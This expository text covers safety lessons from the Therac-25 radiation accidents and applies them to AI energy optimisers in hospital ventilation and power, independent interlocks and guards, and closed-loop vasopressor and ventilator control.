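After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. It depended on how fast they edited the data, and Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough. An AECL engineer failed to reproduce the error until Hager explained this. Experienced operators were therefore more likely to trigger it than a cautious tester. AECL had also made fast entry easier by letting operators copy existing values with the return key, after they complained about retyping data.

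AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger.

### A counter that returned to zero

The 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up his patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment.

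During setup, a test routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. Another routine checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong, but the program skipped this check whenever the counter was zero.

The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 therefore returned it to zero, and the program skipped the check on every 256th run. The operator gave his command during one of these runs, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path.

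AECL repaired the fault by storing a fixed nonzero number on each run instead of counting upwards. The fault had been much harder to find. AECL's tests after the accident showed nothing wrong with the machine, and its engineers spent a week checking the hardware before they turned to the software.

Nobody has established which errors caused the first three accidents. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those at Yakima.

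### The same fault on the Therac-20

An older machine, the Therac-20, provides the best evidence of the value of hardware barriers. Like the Therac-25, it offered both X-rays and electrons, and AECL reused some of its software in the Therac-25. AECL and its French partner CGR had built the Therac-20 around an accelerator that could work without a computer, and had kept that accelerator's protective hardware. Independent circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe conditions. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware.

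After a software error in the Therac-25 killed two patients in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated his own Therac-20. Its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then the problem stopped for months. Borger found that students edited the treatment data in unusual ways, and that some of these editing sequences set off the same error. The Therac-20's protective circuits blew fuses and kept the beam from turning on.

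This comparison is strong evidence because the error was the same in both machines and the circuits explain the different outcomes, although the machines differed in other ways and this was not a controlled experiment. The circuits also hid the problem, since a blown fuse gave staff little reason to suspect the software. The code appeared harmless because the hardware was preventing the harm. Based on this, Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that nobody can judge software safe apart from the system in which it runs.

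### Why the missing barrier mattered more than the bugs

Two unrelated programming errors led to the same hazard, and correcting the first would not have protected the patient harmed by the second. By February 1987 the FDA knew of further problems, including that some editing keys could start the beam and that a very low prescribed dose could make the program substitute values from a hidden table. An FDA official wrote that he was not convinced the list was complete.

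A safety barrier outside the software can work even against errors nobody has predicted. After the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold. The existing design waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a massive dose. According to an FDA report, an AECL quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident, but AECL had not yet installed them. His claim is plausible because the circuit reacts to the beam itself, whatever error produced it.

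The software did contain a check on the turntable, and the Yakima fault disabled it. The check ran on the same computer as the controls and relied on the same shared memory, so it was not independent of them. (How much protection independence adds is a question for the section on hospital air handling and power.)

Before the Tyler accidents, AECL had received several requests for an independent sensor to check the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended one in September 1985, the Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January 1986. AECL did not install one at that time. A position sensor alone might not have saved the Tyler patients, because the turntable there was in the correct position for the treatment on the screen and the beam settings were wrong. The sensor was better suited to the failure at Yakima, where the turntable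 was in a position that should never receive a beam.

Leveson and Turner accept that software can contain useful checks, but argue that it should never have sole responsibility for safety. Hardware costs money and can fail too, but they argue that it usually fails in fewer ways than software, which makes its failures easier to guard against.

AECL's final plan of July 1987 included the pulse circuit, the turntable sensor and an interlock that required the target and filter to be in place for X-ray treatment. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain anyone had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic results. The separate limiter simplified the pump's safety case in the same way.

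### Messages that operators learned to dismiss

The console reported many faults as the word "malfunction" followed by a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. In Tyler the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the machine identified as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. According to Leveson in *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work.

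The dose display was also wrong, because the intense beam overwhelmed the detectors and they gave a low reading. At Tyler the screen showed 6 units when the operator had requested 202. The machine treated the event as a minor "pause", and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P". She did so while the patient was trying to get off the table, and he felt a second shock. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

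Pressing "P" bypassed a safeguard, and operators did it routinely because harmless faults were so frequent. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible, because there were "so many safety mechanisms".

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) describes the case as one of over-trust, in which operators believed the machine over their own expertise. This fits Marietta, where the patient told the technician that she had been burned and the technician replied that it was impossible. It explains less about Tyler, where the operator saw a reading that suggested too little radiation, and even a more sceptical operator would have had almost nothing to check it against.

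After the Hamilton accident, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults stop the treatment completely, so that staff would have to reset the machine. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

### The maker's denials and its risk estimates

AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused the injuries. Soon after the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the electron beam could come on without being spread. Three days later AECL's engineers called back and said it could not. In February 1986 AECL sent Yakima two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries. It gave Tyler the same assurances in March and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found no such fault, so the hospital returned the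 machine to service on 7 April, and it overdosed a second patient there four days later.

These denials also kept hospitals from connecting their cases. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and users learned of other accidents mainly by talking to one another.

AECL's confidence rested partly on a safety analysis from March 1983. The analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained, counting only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random interference. The resulting probabilities, given without justification, were 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy and 1 in 250 million that it would select the wrong mode.

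The machine's record of use could not have supported such numbers. Leveson writes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By the reasoning used earlier for the pump's limiter, 30,000 treatments without an overdose would support a claim that the overdose rate was below about 1 in 10,000 treatments, and only if later treatments resembled the earlier ones.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure and admitted that it was unsure of the cause. It changed the switch system and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the hospital had doubted its first patient's overdose partly because of that figure.

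A later analysis included software, but assigned every kind of software failure the same rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for every possible failure of a car. More usefully, the analysis also had an outside consultant inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty sequence in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex to give high confidence in them. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

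Leveson wrote in 2017 that in every software accident she had studied, someone had used a probability estimate to argue that the accident could not happen. Her experience shows that a very low estimate is poor evidence of safety when the calculation leaves out the component that safety mostly depends on. Accident investigators see only the systems that failed, so we can't tell from her experience how often such estimates are right.

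### How far the lessons apply to AI

Engineers traced the Tyler and Yakima faults to particular instructions and could explain why each repair worked. An error in a learned model may not come from any single faulty line, because the model's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical values that training has adjusted together. Retraining to remove one error can create another. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) notes that the opacity of these models can also make it hard for clinicians to recognise wrong outputs.

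The difference is greater after an accident than before one. Leveson judges that standard testing would probably have missed the Therac-25's known faults because the design was too complex. More systematic methods can reveal such faults in conventional systems. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of the machine and its operator, and finds that the model stayed safe when the operator pressed "enter" repeatedly, but not when she selected the mode again. The researchers already knew about the accidents and did not examine AECL's code, so the result does not prove that the method would have prevented the accidents. The analysis also relied on describing the machine as a small set of distinct states, which is rarely possible for a large learned model.

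The argument for a barrier outside the software is therefore at least as strong for AI. AECL added interlocks where an expert had read the code and still could not vouch for it, and reviewers of a learned model will often be unable to vouch for it either. But the Therac-25 was comparatively easy to guard. A pulse above a certain strength is wrong for every patient, so a simple circuit can detect it. The pump's limiter cannot catch every harmful dose, because a dose that is safe for one patient can harm another.

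Most software accidents also have a different cause from this one. Leveson attributes nearly all of them to flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. An AI model can fail similarly if its developers train it towards a goal that does not match what the patient needs.

The Therac-25 also had a simple safe state, unlike a ventilator or a vasopressor pump. Turning off the beam ended the danger, and the patient could finish treatment another day. In February 1987, the FDA could even ask for routine use of the machine to stop, and the halt lasted until August.

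## AI in hospital air handling and power, and the separation of critical controls

Patients need air, electricity and medical gas all the time, so a hospital cannot shut them off when a controller fails, the way staff could shut off the Therac-25's beam. Engineers need a way to overrule a faulty controller while the equipment keeps running. This need is growing because companies now sell AI that adjusts hospital heating and ventilation to save energy. There is no well-documented case of such AI harming a patient, so the argument for separating critical controls is based on design reasoning and on accidents with conventional machines.

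### What the building does for patients

A patient with tuberculosis breathes out bacteria that can stay in the air for hours. Hospitals put such patients in an airborne infection isolation room, where fans extract more air than they supply. This keeps the pressure in the room slightly below that in the corridor, so air leaks in around the door. In an operating theatre, by contrast, fans supply more air than they extract, and the outward flow keeps dust and germs from the corridor away from the open wound.

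American practice requires a pressure difference of at least 2.5 pascals for an isolation room, which is only about one forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. For a given surplus of extracted air, the pressure difference falls with the square of the area of the gap that air leaks through, so a gap ten times as large leaves a hundredth of the pressure difference. Opening the door removes almost all of it for a moment.

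Ventilation also dilutes airborne contaminants. Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, the volume of air that passes through a room in an hour divided by the room's volume. The main American standard is Standard 170 from ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and air-conditioning engineers. In addenda to the 2021 edition, ASHRAE (2025) gives the air-change values for operating theatres and ASHRAE (2022) gives those for the other two rooms below.

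| Room | Pressure relative to its neighbours | Minimum air changes per hour | Minimum from outdoors | Fewer air changes when empty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne infection isolation room | Negative | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| Operating theatre | Positive | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Protective room for patients with weak immune systems | Positive | 12 | 2 | No |

Where ASHRAE's standard allows fewer air changes in an empty room, the room must still keep its required pressure, and the full rate must return whenever someone is inside. The standard also forbids controls that switch a room between positive and negative pressure.

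The current edition of the standard dates from 2025. ASHE (2025), the society of hospital engineers that developed it with ASHRAE, lists no new air-change rates for theatres or isolation rooms among the main changes. The standard is voluntary until a legal authority adopts it, and authorities enforce different editions.

In the United States, NFPA 99, the National Fire Protection Association's health care facilities code, allows 10 seconds to restore power to the circuits that serve life safety and critical care. An automatic transfer switch detects the loss of mains voltage, signals the generator to start and moves the circuits over to it. The code also requires an alarm when the pressure in medical gas pipes moves 20% above or below normal. A fall in oxygen pressure can affect every ventilator on the same pipe at once.

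Water temperature also needs control, because the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease multiply in lukewarm water. A program that lowered the hot-water temperature to save gas could create this hazard over several weeks, with no sudden failure for staff to notice.

### What AI controls in hospitals now

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the technology. R-Zero (2026), an American company, announced in July that Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford was using its AI platform. The software uses live data to estimate how many people are in each space, then changes the heating, cooling and ventilation setpoints without a person approving each change. The hospital's existing controllers adjust the equipment to meet the new setpoints. R-Zero describes its healthcare market as non-clinical facilities, and its announcement does not say that the software controls isolation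 rooms or operating theatres.

About two weeks earlier, R-Zero (2026) had claimed a 30% cut in heating and cooling energy at an unnamed children's hospital system. The building has 521,000 square feet of floor space (about 48,000 square metres), and the saving was 23,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If that is 30% of the energy, the total was about 77,000 kWh, or 0.15 kWh per square foot. That is far too little to heat and cool a whole hospital building for a year, so the figures must cover a short period or a small part of the building. A customer quoted in R-Zero's *Stanford Medicine Children's Health cuts HVAC energy 30%* reported the saving only "in some areas". The company also claims that occupants stayed comfortable but gives no results for room pressure or infections.

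Johnson Controls' *Hospital gains visibility into OR conditions* describes a pilot in two of an unnamed hospital's more than 30 theatres. Occupancy sensors and the surgical schedule trigger lower ventilation when a theatre is empty, without any action by clinical staff. The hospital had abandoned an earlier attempt because it disrupted clinical work. The company, which makes building equipment, claims savings of $5,000 per theatre per year and, in *Designed to Think Ahead for Operating Room Efficiency*, energy savings of 40% per theatre. Its product page, *Smarter HVAC control for your operating room*, refers to "algorithms" that work out whether a room is occupied. These could be fixed rules, so the pilot may not involve AI.

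Security Informed (2025) reports that Siemens installed an AI-based building platform at San Juan de Dios Hospital in Seville, Spain, and cut the operating costs of "the analyzed assets" by 35%. This is also the vendor's figure, and it does not show what share of the hospital's equipment was analyzed.

Savings measured in small pilots call for extra caution. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) concludes that these figures are often too high. One plausible reason is that heat moves between rooms, so adjacent rooms outside the pilot provide some of the heating or cooling for the rooms in it.

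The best evidence on how patients are affected comes from conventional automation. Cleveland Clinic's *Lower Air Turnover in Unoccupied ORs Shows Safety and Savings Potential* (2026) summarises a study by its surgeons in *JAMA Surgery*. In 55 theatres, automatic controls reduced ventilation from 21 air changes per hour to between four and six whenever the room was empty. The researchers compared 58,742 operations in the year before the change with 69,136 in the year after.

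After adjusting for other differences, the study found no link between the reductions and wound infections. The odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.05), so the data fit anything from a 13% fall in the odds of infection to a 5% rise. The study also found no link with deaths or intensive care admissions. Because it compared two periods, an unrelated improvement in infection control could have hidden a small harm. It is still much better evidence than a vendor's pilot because it is large and measures patient outcomes.

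The theatres saved about 1.35 million kWh a year, or 24,500 kWh each. One theatre saved more in a year than R-Zero reported for its whole project. Each theatre saved about $2,450 a year in electricity, half of what Johnson Controls claims, although energy prices differ and the company may also have counted heating.

AI in building control also faces practical obstacles outside hospitals, including cost, lack of trust and the absence of automation systems in most commercial buildings, according to NIST, the American standards institute. There is no good public evidence that any hospital has given AI direct control of emergency power, medical gas or water.

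### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on adding AI to equipment of this kind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

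The guidance is voluntary and was not written for hospitals. Its examples include dams, wastewater and traffic, and its acknowledged contributors include an oil company and several technology firms, but no hospital. Its definition of OT does include building management systems, so the advice applies to hospital ventilation in principle. The advice reflects the judgement of security agencies, and nobody has yet shown that following it reduces accidents.

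CISA and its partners sort AI uses with the Purdue model, a common framework that arranges industrial systems in levels, from devices that touch the physical process up to the office network. They give no hospital examples, but an isolation room might fit the model like this.

| Purdue level | Possible hospital example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, fan, damper | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
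| 1: local controllers | Controller for one room | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen for one ward's ventilation | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Server that stores readings from the whole hospital | Predicting maintenance needs; advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Energy reports, purchasing, email | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of exported data |

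Predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. An energy optimiser changes setpoints, but none of the uses listed for levels above 1 involves doing so. The level 1 entry also needs care in a hospital, because a fault in an AI model could stop the negative pressure control for an isolation room if both run on the same controller.

CISA prefers designs in which the building's network pushes readings out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI supplier then has no open route to the fans. This works for AI that only gives advice, such as predicting which fan will need a new bearing, but an optimiser needs some route for its commands. R-Zero, for example, describes its product as working continuously inside the control loop. A hospital could reduce the risk from such a route by having its own gateway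 collect the optimiser's requests every few minutes, check them and pass on only those within fixed limits.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop because of concerns about safety and delay. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when to involve a person.

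Owners should also set thresholds at which the equipment returns to non-AI control. A hospital might go back to its fixed ventilation schedule after three rejected requests in a day, or whenever the optimiser's forecast of room temperature is wrong by more than two degrees. This only works if the fixed schedule stays installed and in working order. CISA warns that staff can lose the skill to run equipment by hand once they rely on AI, much as hospital staff lose practice with paper records.

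The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT), because they can produce plausible but false information. A model could still summarise maintenance records for an engineer, provided that a false summary cannot by itself change airflow.

One of the guidance's own examples would need changing for a hospital. It describes an imaginary company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists from a wrong prediction is that the company replaces equipment too early. For a hospital, a missed fault is worse, because the generator may then fail to start during a power cut. A hospital that bought such a tool would need to continue its routine test runs, whatever the tool predicted. (Whether the EU's AI Act covers building systems is a matter for the section on American, British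 and European rules.)

### An isolation room with two barriers

Suppose a hospital installs an energy optimiser that sends airflow requests to every room. A patient with tuberculosis, asleep in an isolation room, has not moved for an hour, so the motion sensor reports that the room is empty and the optimiser requests 6 air changes per hour instead of 12.

If the air mixes perfectly, the concentration of bacteria the patient breathes out reaches a steady level inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour, so halving the air changes doubles the concentration. After the patient leaves, the fraction remaining after *t* hours at *N* air changes per hour is e^(−*Nt*). Removing 90% takes 2.3/*N* hours, which is about 12 minutes at 12 air changes per hour and 23 minutes at 6. Real rooms mix less well and take longer. ASHRAE uses the same reasoning for some emergency department rooms,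 where controls must not reduce the airflow until the room has been empty for 20 minutes.

The room's local controller is the first barrier. It maintains a fixed minimum of 12 air changes per hour whenever a nurse has set a switch by the door to "isolation". It does not use the motion sensor, so it rejects the request to reduce airflow, keeps the rate at 12 and records the event for the hospital's engineers.

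Suppose the local controller is faulty and slows the exhaust fan anyway. The supply fan keeps running as before, so the room's pressure rises towards the corridor's. A separate pressure switch, with its own sensing tube and wire to the fan, detects when the difference falls below 2.5 pascals, then forces the exhaust fan to full speed and sounds an alarm. The switch has to wait perhaps a minute before acting, or it would trip every time someone opened the door.

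If the controller slows the supply and exhaust fans together, airflow can fall to only 6 air changes per hour while the room stays at negative pressure, so the pressure switch does not detect the problem. A safety case that includes protection against poor dilution would need a separate airflow sensor in the exhaust duct.

Full exhaust is the right fallback only for this kind of room. In an operating theatre, it would pull in unfiltered air from the corridor. Full exhaust also needs electricity, so the exhaust fan must be on an emergency circuit.

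Power systems can use the same structure. An optimiser might discharge the hospital's backup batteries when electricity is expensive, leaving them nearly empty if the mains then fails. A separate battery controller could prevent this by stopping the discharge while the batteries still hold enough charge to carry the load until the generator takes over. The transfer switch would accept no commands from the optimiser.

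### What a shared sensor does to the arithmetic

To see how much the pressure switch adds, leave the local controller out of the calculation. A cautious reviewer might do this anyway, since the controller takes messages from the same network as the optimiser. Suppose the room receives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and the interlock fails to stop one unsafe command in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, unsafe commands get through at a rate of

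1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million per hour.

For one room this is about once in 114 years. For a hospital with 20 such rooms, it is about once in six years.

Now suppose that the installer saved money by connecting the interlock to the pressure sensor that the optimiser already uses. The sensor's tube becomes blocked, and it reports a strongly negative pressure whatever happens in the room. The optimiser reduces the exhaust because there seems to be pressure to spare, and the interlock does nothing for the same reason. If 2% of unsafe commands arise in this way, the interlock stops none of them:

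- The other 98% of commands contribute 0.98 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 0.98 per million hours.
- The 2% with the shared fault contribute 0.02 × 1/1,000 × 1, or 20 per million hours.

The total is 20.98 per million hours, about 21 times higher than before. In the hospital with 20 rooms, an unsafe command would now get through roughly every three months.

In general, if *u* is the rate of unsafe commands, *p* the chance that the interlock fails and *s* the share of unsafe commands that come from faults shared with the interlock, unsafe commands get past the interlock at a rate of *u* × [(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s*]. A better interlock reduces only the (1 − *s*) × *p* term. Installing one that fails once in 10,000 demands would lower the total from 20.98 to 20.1 per million hours, while keeping the old interlock and cutting *s* from 2% to 0.2% would lower it to 3.

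The numbers are invented, and the factor of 21 depends on them. With an interlock that fails one time in ten, the same 2% would raise the rate by only 18%. The better the interlock, the more a shared fault matters, so engineers with a very reliable interlock should be the most careful to check what it shares with the rest of the system.

*s* is the hardest of the three numbers to know. If engineers examined 150 unsafe commands and found no shared fault behind any, they could claim with 95% confidence that *s* was below about 2%. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, 20 rooms would take about ten months to produce 150. Fitting a separate sensor is quicker, but it does not bring *s* to zero. Two sensors of the same model can share a design fault, and a technician who calibrates both on the same morning can make the same mistake on both.

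### How far to trust the AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain why the argument for safety should rest mostly on the guard. Engineers justify trust in aircraft software by specifying what it must do, understanding how it works, and showing by review, analysis and testing that it meets the specification. Nobody can currently understand a learned model in this detail, so engineers can only test it from the outside, with random inputs, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and checks on how it handles disturbances. Bloomfield and Rushby, who both have long experience in assuring critical systems, judge that these methods give very low confidence.

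A separate interlock can make a strong safety claim practical to test. By the rule used earlier for the pump's limiter, a claim of less than one unsafe event per million hours needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. Twenty isolation rooms would take 17 years to accumulate those hours, and any update to the model would restart the count. A claim of less than one unsafe command per 1,000 hours needs only 3,000 hours, which the same rooms would accumulate in about a week. The hospital can then test the interlock separately with 3,000 simulated demands and multiply the two results, if it can also show that the failures are independent.

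Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another component has to compensate. Their main candidate is a guard, a simpler device that checks the system's behaviour while it runs and that engineers can assure to a high standard. A guard works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding the cheapest airflow for 500 rooms is difficult, but two sensors are enough to check that one room has 12 air changes per hour and a pressure difference of 2.5 pascals.

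A system's viability domain is the range of conditions in which it stays safe. Operators of a nuclear reactor protect the core by watching a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without a detailed picture of everything inside it, and an isolation room is simpler than a reactor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes keeping machine learning out of the guards as a reasonable choice, because a learned guard may be impossible to verify and guards need more assurance than the component they check.

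A hospital could instead install a second, independently developed optimiser and act only when the two agree. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this kind of diversity makes a system more reliable. They doubt that it helps much in a safety case, because nobody can say how much more reliable the system becomes and engineers cannot assume that the two programs fail independently. For example, two optimisers trained on data from the same faulty sensors could make the same errors.

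They also criticize developers who respond to a dangerous output only by adjusting the model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse, because it relies on the suspect component to protect against itself.

A guard can still fail because its specification is wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, software-related accidents in modern aircraft have come from faulty requirements, never from software that failed to meet its specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Leveson reached a similar view of software accidents in general. For the isolation room, the equivalent mistake would be to fit the pressure switch without considering that both fans might slow together. Safeguards can also introduce hazards, so the safety case has to cover a pressure switch that trips by mistake.

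Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about general-purpose AI models and argue from experience, without new measurements. Their reasoning transfers well to ventilation because engineers can state the safe range in a few numbers and measure it directly. Under their approach, the hospital needs to know roughly how often the optimiser makes unsafe requests, but does not need to trust any particular request.

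### What limits and human approval cost

Tight limits prevent much of the saving an optimiser could make. The power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so halving the airflow can in theory cut fan power by seven-eighths. A guard that holds every occupied isolation room at 12 air changes per hour rules out that saving, so the hospital spends more on energy and produces more emissions.

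The Cleveland Clinic theatres show that hospitals can still save a lot within the limits, because an empty room can run at a much lower ventilation rate. But those theatres used automatic setbacks, and the hospital's account doesn't suggest that they needed AI. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against buying AI for this job than against having limits. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose AI. To justify its cost, an AI optimiser would have to do things that a simple rule does badly, such as forecasting which theatres the surgeons will need tomorrow or deciding when to run the hospital's chillers. Much of that work happens in the central plant, where errors usually take longer to affect patients, so engineers have more time to correct them.

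Some limits may also be stricter than patients need. Benjamin Miller, a surgeon who worked on the Cleveland Clinic study, points out that the figure of 20 air changes comes from modelling particles around the operating table and that no clinical evidence supports it. If a clinical study shows that a lower rate is safe, ASHRAE can change the standard and hospitals can change the limit in the guard. Letting an optimiser find the lower rate by trial and error would be a poor substitute for a study, because the optimiser learns from energy use and occupancy, while wound infections appear days later in patients' records.

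Human approval has a different weakness, which is speed. An optimiser that updates 500 rooms every five minutes produces 6,000 requests an hour. Nobody can review that many properly, and a person told to approve each one would soon accept them all without looking, a form of automation bias. The problem is clearer with emergency power, where the transfer switch must operate within 10 seconds and an engineer may need longer than that to reach a screen.

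CISA's guidance partly allows for this, since it accepts thresholds for calling in a person when something looks wrong. But for fast hazards, calling a person is too late unless an automatic device has already acted. The pressure switch has to restore the exhaust and the transfer switch has to start the generator, both without waiting for approval.

People are better placed to make the slower decisions. Before installation, infection specialists and engineers set the minimum at 12 air changes and decide who may alter it. After an alarm, staff decide whether to move the patient, and an engineer decides whether to disconnect the optimiser from the whole ward. The guard gives them time because, with the exhaust at full speed, the room can stay at negative pressure for as long as the fan has power, while the engineer looks for the fault.

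## Closed-loop drug delivery and breathing support, where switching off is not safe

No fixed dose of a blood-pressure drug is as safe a fallback as full exhaust is for an isolation room. Too little deprives the patient's organs of blood, too much strains the heart, and the right dose changes with the illness. Machines that adjust such treatments automatically therefore need a way to keep treating the patient after a fault. Most machines tested in randomised trials use conventional control, without AI. They often hold a measured value closer to its target than staff do, but the trials have not shown that patients recover better.

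### Delay and differences between patients

Every part of a closed loop adds delay. The sensor takes a moment to register a change, the algorithm responds only at its next update, and a drug has to travel down the tubing before it can act.

The time a drug takes to travel through the tubing can also affect safety. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (Cour, Bénet and colleagues, 2016) studied 764 occasions on which smart pumps in a French ICU switched from a nearly empty syringe of norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor, to a full one. Mean blood pressure changed by more than 25% after 15% of the switches. About half of these incidents followed a change in the drug's concentration, although only 15% of switches involved one. The pump adjusted its flow for the new concentration immediately, but the tubing still held the old solution,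 so the patient probably received the wrong dose for a while.

Patients also differ in how strongly they respond. Suppose a pump updates once a minute and changes the drug rate by *K* units for every mmHg between the reading and the setpoint. In a particular patient, each unit moves the pressure by *G* mmHg. If the drug takes full effect before the next update, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − *KG*. Starting from a pressure 10 mmHg too low:

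- With *KG* = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 5 and then 2.5.
- In a patient three times as sensitive, *KG* = 1.5. The pressure overshoots by 5, then falls short by 2.5, and settles.
- In a patient five times as sensitive, *KG* = 2.5. The pressure overshoots by 15, then falls short by 22.5, and the swings keep growing.

The loop is stable only if *KG* is below 2. If the drug takes one extra update to act, the limit drops to 1, and the pump that settled in the second patient produces growing swings. A designer can make the pump respond more gradually by cutting *K* to a fifth of its value, but it would then take about seven minutes instead of one to halve the gap in the first patient.

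Blood pressure in real patients is harder to control than this, because their sensitivity to the drug changes during treatment and other drugs or a change of position can disturb their blood pressure. The FDA asks manufacturers to measure these delays and variations, including the worst cases, in the patients who will use the device.

### Fixed rules and learned controllers

Many of the tested machines use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It adds three corrections, based on the present gap between the measured value and its target, the accumulated past gaps and how fast the gap is changing. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviews six randomised trials of automatic vasopressor pumps. The controllers it describes used PID, other predictive rules or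 fuzzy logic, which works with graded conditions such as "slightly low and falling".

INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated ventilator mode, also relies on formulas. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of a trial discussed below, it calculates the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work. It then adjusts both using the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, and it adjusts oxygen and airway pressure using a pulse oximeter. SEDASYS, a sedation machine no longer on sale, used a negative-feedback algorithm, according to FDA's *Product Classification*.

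None of these descriptions mentions machine learning, but they cover only a few devices, so other closed-loop products on the market may use it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to adapt insulin doses.

FDA recognises machine learning as one way to design a controller, alongside mathematical models of the body and rules taken from clinical guidelines. It asks manufacturers to describe the learned model, how they trained it, and how well the training patients represent the intended ones. FDA gives no other specific advice on machine learning in the guidance and tells manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency. Engineers can calculate a stability limit for a simple fixed rule, as above, but for a large learned model they usually have to rely much more on testing.

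### A transducer that slips 20 centimetres

The woman with septic shock has a catheter in an artery at her wrist. Fluid-filled tubing connects it to a pressure transducer on a pole beside the bed. The transducer turns pressure into an electrical signal and must be level with her heart. If it is lower, the weight of the fluid in the tubing adds to the reading. *Should I Target the Blood Pressure from the Arterial Line* (Zamith, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the error as 7.5 mmHg for every 10 cm.

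In this invented case, a pump is holding a patient's mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg when the transducer slips 20 cm down the pole. The monitor now reads about 15 mmHg too high and shows 80, so the pump keeps reducing the drug dose until the monitor shows 65 again. By then, her true pressure is about 50. The display looks normal, and the algorithm and the pump have both worked as designed.

| Check | Does it catch the error? | Reason |
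|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure alarm set at 60 mmHg | No | It uses the same transducer, which never reads below 65. |
| Maximum-dose limiter | No | The dose is falling. |
| Check on the shape of the pressure wave | No | The extra pressure raises the whole wave without changing its shape. |
| Re-zeroing the transducer where it hangs | No | A transducer opened to the air at its own level reads zero at any height. |
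| Alarm for a sudden jump in the reading | Possibly | A quick slip triggers it, but so can pain or coughing. |
| Separate blood-pressure cuff on the arm | Often | It does not depend on the transducer. |
| Nurse compares the transducer's height with the heart | Yes | This checks the cause directly. |
| Nurse examines the patient | Yes, but perhaps late | Cold skin, low urine output and rising blood lactate can follow poor blood flow. |

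The falling dose doesn't give the error away either, because a patient who is recovering from septic shock also needs less of the drug.

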